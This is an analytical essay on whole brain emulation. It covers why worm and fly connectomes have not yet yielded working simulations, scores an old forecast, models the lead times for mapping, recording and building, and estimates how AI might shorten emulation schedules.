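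Expansion microscopy is difficult in worms because their tough outer skin often keeps the labels out. One protocol expands the worm up to 20 times, for a resolution of 25 nanometres, but Zanichelli and colleagues list making the technique reliable in worms as a separate project.

Gene expression is easier to measure. Biologists have already measured which genes are active in each type of worm neuron, and Lappalainen and colleagues used similar data to assign most of the signs in their visual networks. If a receptor's gene is active, the cell probably makes that receptor, but the data don't show how many copies it makes or which synapses have them. Gene expression can also suggest the wrong sign, as it does for the effect of the worm neuron AFD on AIY.

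Knowing the molecules is still only half of the task. A modeller also needs a rule that turns them into numbers for the neuron equation, for example

$$
w_{ij}\approx F(r_{ij},\,a_{ij})
$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of a synapse, $r_{ij}$ is the number of labelled receptors and $a_{ij}$ is the area of the synapse. Researchers could learn $F$ by stimulating and recording neurons in a living animal, labelling the same animal's tissue afterwards, and fitting the measured strengths to the labels. They would then test the rule on animals they had not used for the fit. A similar rule could link labelled ion channels to the membrane conductances that matter so much in the crab.

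Using the same animal for both steps avoids the averaging problem described earlier, because labels could recover each animal's own working combination of conductances.

How accurate the rule must be depends on the circuit. Lappalainen and colleagues' artificial networks gave good predictions even when estimates of connection strength were off by up to half. The networks that Yad and Nabila trained to hold a heading became much less accurate when all their weights changed by 1%. For a circuit like that, a modeller would probably have to start with rough values from labels and add a process that tunes them. Modellers also cannot determine a synapse's learning rule from labels.

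Boyden and Kording suggest that researchers might instead calculate a neuron's behaviour from its molecules, using computer models of how proteins move and interact. This would require much less data from living animals, but nobody has done it for a whole neuron.

### Brains too large to record

Modellers of a mouse or human brain have little choice but to infer function from structure. Light scatters in thick tissue, so microscopes can image mainly the upper layers of a mammal's brain. Stronger light heats the tissue, and electrodes displace it. Researchers can cut a preserved brain into pieces and image them on many microscopes at once, but they have to record a living brain while it is intact and active. Zanichelli and colleagues consider mapping a mammal's brain difficult, but not fundamentally limited in the way that recording all of its activity appears to be. They describe increasing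 the number of mouse neurons recorded from 1 million to 100 million as a key challenge for the next decade, and warn that physical limits may eventually cap the number.

Perturbation experiments become impractical too. A human cortical neuron has about 10,000 inputs, which form 50 million pairs. If every pair could interact, recording would take more than 140 years by Haspel and colleagues' formula, even with the ability to stimulate every input. They conclude that measuring such neurons directly seems infeasible, and propose using the worm to learn how to predict interactions from labelled connectomes.

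A rule learned only from worms might not work in mammals, because most worm neurons use graded signals and most mammalian neurons fire spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want matching data from larval zebrafish and fruit flies as well. Researchers could then apply the rule to a mapped mouse brain and compare its predictions with recordings from the small share of neurons they can reach.

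## What the record implies for lead times

Making these measurements would take years, and any forecast of brain emulation has to include that time. The worm and the fly seem to support opposite estimates of how long to allow. The worm's wiring diagram was published in 1986 and there is still no working simulation, while a model that predicts parts of the fly's behaviour was published alongside the map of its brain.

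| Map | What followed | Lag | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | Hiroshima University's model, 2004 | 18 years | Retreat from a virtual poke, as its makers had fitted it to do |
| Worm, 1986 | Signal propagation atlas, 2023 | 37 years | Measure how neurons respond to one another (data for a model) |
| Worm, 1986 | BAAIWorm, 2024 | 38 years | Steer a simulated body to food, using 136 fitted neurons |
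| Fly brain, 2024 | Shiu and colleagues' brain model, 2024 | None | Predict which cells drive feeding and grooming |
| Fly brain and nerve cord, 2025 preprint | Minnick and colleagues' embodied model, October 2026 | About a year | Carry signals along known pathways and reach odours without training |
| Worm, 1986 | Nothing yet | 40 years so far | Reproduce the animal's behaviour across the conditions it meets |
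| Fly brain, 2024 | Nothing yet | Two years so far | The same |

The lag depends more on the criterion for success than on the animal. The worm's lag was zero too if a map only has to explain one reflex, because Chalfie and Sulston used the micrographs to study the touch response before the full map was published. If a model has to reproduce everything the animal does, the fly's lag started only recently and hasn't ended.

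By the loosest criterion, a model can even come before the map. In 2024 a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of real speed. Schons (2026) explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the group had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. Schons led the project behind the report by Zanichelli and colleagues.

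Others would set a much stricter test. The Asterisk history calls for a simulated worm that responds to a poke or a flash of light as a real one would, and keeps behaving like a worm without accumulating errors. In *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms* (2014), the blogger Jeff Kaufman proposed training two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus, scanning both, and checking whether each simulated worm responds as the original had learned to. According to a comment on the 2021 LessWrong post, researchers at the cryonics organisation Alcor trained worms to react to a smell and found that they still did so after freezing and revival. The memory evidently survives preservation, but nobody has yet read a memory from a scan, as Kaufman's test would require.

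The lag also depends on the starting date. The data for the female brain-and-cord map came out with the preprint, The Transmitter reported, so modellers could begin long before the journal version appeared in June 2026. Counting from June would cut the lag to four months. An emulation's lead time runs from the start of the programme, so it includes the mapping as well as these lags. Mapping the FlyWire brain took about five years.

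### Whether the worm is a fair guide

Much of the functional data for the circuits in the fly models existed before the wiring map did. Minnick and colleagues could test so many pathways because experimenters already knew what many single cell types do. In the worm, the map came first, and the tools for recording most of the neurons arrived decades later.

The worm is also harder to record than its size suggests. Schons notes that while a worm crawls, its head swings sideways by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that no current algorithm can follow. Methods that work in one species often fail in another, so a larger animal, such as a larval zebrafish, can be easier to record.

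Fly modellers have made quick progress on circuits that biologists had already studied cell by cell. For the other circuits, they will lack the same kind of data that worm modellers lacked, in a brain with more than 400 times as many neurons. Nobody has recorded more than about 1% of the fly's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, according to Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. The worm is therefore a poor guide to how soon the first useful fly model should have appeared, but it may be a fair guide to later progress on the fly.

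### Forty years with 302 neurons

The pessimistic reading of the worm's history dates from 2011, when Kaufman reviewed the attempts to simulate it. He found that groups tried for a while and moved on, leaving models with pieces filled in by guesswork. The 2021 LessWrong post quotes his conclusion that whole brain emulation was "a very long way out, probably hundreds of years". He meant human brains, and after readers objected, he revised the claim to say he doubted anyone would be uploaded this century. Fifteen years later, his reasoning still has force. The wiring was public and computers were fast enough, yet after 25 years no one had built a working simulation of the worm.

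This argument works only if people were trying hard for most of that time, and the evidence suggests they were not. Dalrymple, who started Nemaload, later described how little work went into a machine for uploading worms between 2014 and 2017. Once or twice, a summer student in Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT looked into it for a month, which Dalrymple guessed was 3 to 8% of the world's total effort. If so, the total was between one and six person-years over four years.

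Dalrymple argues that few researchers took on the project because it offered academics poor rewards. It needed advances in at least six fields, had no obvious medical use, and produced little of scientific interest until every part worked. A recording of half the neurons might predict whether a worm is searching for food, but an experimenter can see that by looking at the worm. Poor rewards would keep researchers away whether the problem was hard or easy, so we can infer little about its difficulty from their absence.

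A commenter on LessWrong made the same point with rockets. Airliners could land automatically by 1964, but SpaceX did not land a booster upright until 2015. If a poorly funded laboratory had promised an upright landing by 1980 and failed, observers would have been wrong to conclude that the technology was centuries away. Another commenter replied that the experimental DC-X rocket had already landed upright in 1993, on a budget of $60 million. The comparison gives the optimists only limited support, because rocket engineers knew the equations of motion, whereas worm modellers still lack many of the values their equations need.

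### Few people and new tools

The optimistic reading is that serious work on the worm has barely started. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people working directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 when overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included. Schons compares this with the James Webb Space Telescope, which involved more than 10,000 people. The FlyWire paper credits about 300 people, and OpenWorm lists about 125 after a decade.

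Estimates of funding are less reliable. In the summary of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues put global funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years. They must be using a narrow definition, since the US government's BRAIN Initiative alone received $680 million in 2023. Very little neuroscience funding went to simulating worms.

The necessary tools are recent too. Neuroscientists first used optogenetics to control neurons in 2005. The GCaMP6 calcium sensors arrived from 2013, then came two faster microscopes, diSPIM in 2014 and SCAPE in 2015. The NeuroPAL colour labels appeared in 2021. Counted from then, the worm's lag is five years, and the signal propagation atlas followed NeuroPAL by only two years.

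Those two years are the best evidence for the optimistic reading, because experimenters made the measurement Dalrymple wanted soon after the tools existed. But optogenetics, GCaMP6 and NeuroPAL each removed one obstacle and left others, such as the shortage of sensors for neuropeptides. This weakens the argument from tools, because someone could explain every future delay by pointing to a tool that had only just arrived. The Human Brain Project showed that money alone doesn't guarantee success either.

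A well-funded attempt to simulate the worm's nervous system with present tools would help to settle how hard the problem is. If it failed after ten years, that would be much stronger evidence for the pessimists than forty years of small projects. For now, the long delay is weak evidence about the problem's difficulty, but much stronger evidence that a wiring diagram does not by itself lead to a simulation.

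### Dalrymple's forecast

The worm also provides a forecast that we can score. In 2011 Dalrymple wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. When another user asked for probabilities, he gave two:

| Prediction | Dalrymple's probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system by 8 June 2014 | 76% | No | 0.58 |
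| The same by 1 January 2020 | 99.8% | No | 0.996 |

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. Dalrymple would have done better by answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25. Another user gave a 90% chance that nobody would emulate the worm by 2015, reasoning that first-year doctoral students are usually too optimistic, and scored 0.01.

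Dalrymple also explained the remaining 0.2%. He allowed 0.04% for an event that disrupted neuroscience or civilisation, and 0.16% for the task being so hard that it took eight years. He did not allow for the money running out and almost everyone stopping, which is what happened. He later said he had been overconfident about the technology of 2012, and even more overconfident that people would keep working on it.

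The error is easy to see because the prediction required advances in all six fields. If each advance had an independent 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance of getting all six would be $0.9^6$, or 53%. To be 99.8% sure of all six, Dalrymple would have needed to be 99.97% sure of each.

One failed forecast is a reason to be careful with dates from people who run emulation projects, including the current ones, and to ask whether a forecast allows for the project losing its funding. It is not enough evidence to estimate how long simulating the worm will take.

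### Adding up the steps

A simple model of lead time has three parts. Let $M$ be the years needed for mapping, $F$ the years for collecting functional data, and $B$ the years for building and testing the model. If a programme does them one after another, the lead time is

$$
L=M+F+B
$$

If it maps and records at the same time, the lead time is

$$
L=\max(M,F)+B
$$

The numbers below are illustrative. Five years is roughly how long the FlyWire map took, and three years is what Schons allows for recording 50 insect brains. Twenty years is the low end of Schons's estimate of how long mouse recording will take to catch up with mapping. The two years for building and testing are a guess.

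| Case | $M$ | $F$ | $B$ | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small brain, slow tracing | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Small brain, automated tracing | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Brain that is hard to record | 5 | 20 | 2 | 27 | 22 |
| The same, with automated tracing | 1 | 20 | 2 | 23 | 22 |

Someone who counts only the mapping would predict five years in the first case, but the lead time is seven or ten. This error grows as mapping gets faster. Automated tracing cuts the mapping-only forecast from five years to one, but it cuts the parallel lead time for the small brain only from seven years to five. It doesn't shorten the parallel lead time for the brain that is hard to record.

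Forecasts for the mouse show how quickly $M$ can change. In 2023 a Wellcome Trust report estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading alone. Google's PATHFINDER software has since made it possible to proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, up from about 800. Schons now thinks a mouse map could take about five years and $100 million. Faster mapping wouldn't make a mouse's deeper neurons any easier to record.

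Recording and mapping can't always overlap fully, because the most useful data come from recording an animal's neural activity and then mapping the same animal's wiring. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google began such a project with larval zebrafish in 2019. After hundreds of attempts they recorded 70,000 neurons in one fish, and they expected to finish its connectome in 2026, seven years after they started. A programme with many animals can save time by mapping the first while recording the next. If recording took three years in total and mapping each brain took one year, the programme could have all its data after about four years.

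The seven-year lead time also depends on the first attempt working. The fly models of 2024 failed in ways that required new data on neuropeptides, gap junctions and background activity. If each such failure adds two years of measurement and another year of building, two failures would raise the lead time to 13 years.

### Published dates and costs

Schons gives the most detailed current estimates, counted here from October 2025. The costs for the mouse and human come from Schons's 2026 essay:

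| Target | Optimistic date | Conservative date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | 2028 to 2033 | None given | About $100 million |
| Mouse | Mid-2030s | 10 to 20 years later | About $1 billion, possibly ten times as much |
| Human | Late 2040s | 20 to 50 years later | Tens of billions of dollars, possibly ten times as much |

In their summary, Zanichelli and colleagues similarly expect that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade and cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, because experimenters can now come close to collecting every kind of data from a brain of this size. Muir's article for the Allen Institute repeats the range of three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish and puts a human emulation a few decades away. These estimates are not independent, because Schons co-wrote the report with Anton Arkhipov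 of the Allen Institute, whom Muir interviewed about it.

The $100 million for an insect covers 50 recordings ($25 million), maps of the same 50 brains ($50 million), work on a simulated body and neuromodulators ($10 million), and a reserve of $15 million. But Schons's definition of a faithful emulation also requires the growth and pruning of connections and interacting neuromodulators, and the budget has only question marks for the further experiments these would need. The figure is therefore closer to a minimum, and perhaps the date is too. An emulation of a few seconds of behaviour with fixed synapses could plausibly be completed within that budget and by that date.

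Schons thinks that recording a whole mouse brain may have to wait until late this century, if it ever becomes possible, so a mouse emulation in the 2030s would require inferring most of the functional data from structure. This method is unproven, but it has some support. In 2021 Holler and colleagues combined electrical recordings with electron microscopy in the mouse cortex and found that a synapse's size predicts its strength. Schons allows two to ten years just to establish whether the method works at scale. If that took ten years, the answer would arrive in the mid-2030s, when the emulation is already due on the optimistic timeline.

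For humans, Schons starts from the thousandfold difference in neurons between a mouse and a human. If costs halve every two years, they fall a thousandfold in about 20 years, which would put a human emulation in the mid-2050s. An emulation by the late 2040s would require costs to fall faster than that, though not as fast as they did for DNA sequencing. The estimate of tens of billions of dollars for the whole emulation depends on a similar improvement, because Schons's own extrapolation from the mouse puts the first human map alone at about $100 billion.

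All these dates are for emulations of generic brains, which would combine data from many individuals and so would not have any particular person's memories. An emulation that could pass Kaufman's test, even for a worm, would need a further advance.

### How AI could change the schedule

Most forecasts for AI give shorter lead times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (November 2026) expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The update gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

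If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will outperform human experts before anyone emulates even a fly. If Erdil's median date is right, emulations of a fly and perhaps a mouse could come before such AI. Both forecasts put such AI before human emulation, even on Schons's optimistic schedule. But such AI would also work on brain emulation, so human emulation could arrive before the late 2040s.

How much AI helps depends on which steps are slow. It already does most of the tracing, and it could speed up model fitting, software and the choice of experiments. In effect, it could also add thousands of modellers to a field of a few hundred. Schons is sceptical that such gains would multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another, because chemistry and physics set the pace of many of them. A rough division of the first case above shows the effect:

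| Step | Total years | Work that AI could speed up | Work that waits on tissue or animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | 5 | 4 (tracing and correcting) | 1 (preparing and imaging) |
| Functional data | 3 | 1 (design and analysis) | 2 (breeding and recording) |
| Building and testing | 2 | 1.5 (programming and fitting) | 0.5 (checking against living animals) |

If AI did its share of the work ten times as fast, mapping would take 1.4 years, functional data 2.1 and building 0.65. The parallel lead time would fall from 7 years to 2.75. If AI did its share instantly, the lead time would still be 2.5 years, so almost all the benefit comes from the first tenfold gain. To shorten it further, the programme would have to spend money on more microscopes, animals and robots. Fifty recordings in three years is about one every three weeks, and several laboratories working in parallel could go much faster.

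Some delays would remain whatever the budget. Breeding a new strain takes several generations. Measuring how a synapse changes over a week takes a week, and checking a model against an animal's whole life takes about two weeks for a worm, two months for a fly and two years for a mouse. Each time a test reveals a missing measurement, some of this waiting has to be repeated.

A human emulation would probably take at least a year even if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow. Preparing the tissue would take weeks, even with unlimited equipment. To learn how synapses change, researchers might grow human neurons in dishes, which need one to three months to mature before an experiment can begin. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers couldn't go back to measure a molecule that the scan had missed. They would therefore want to scan and emulate at least one whole mouse brain before trying a human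 one.
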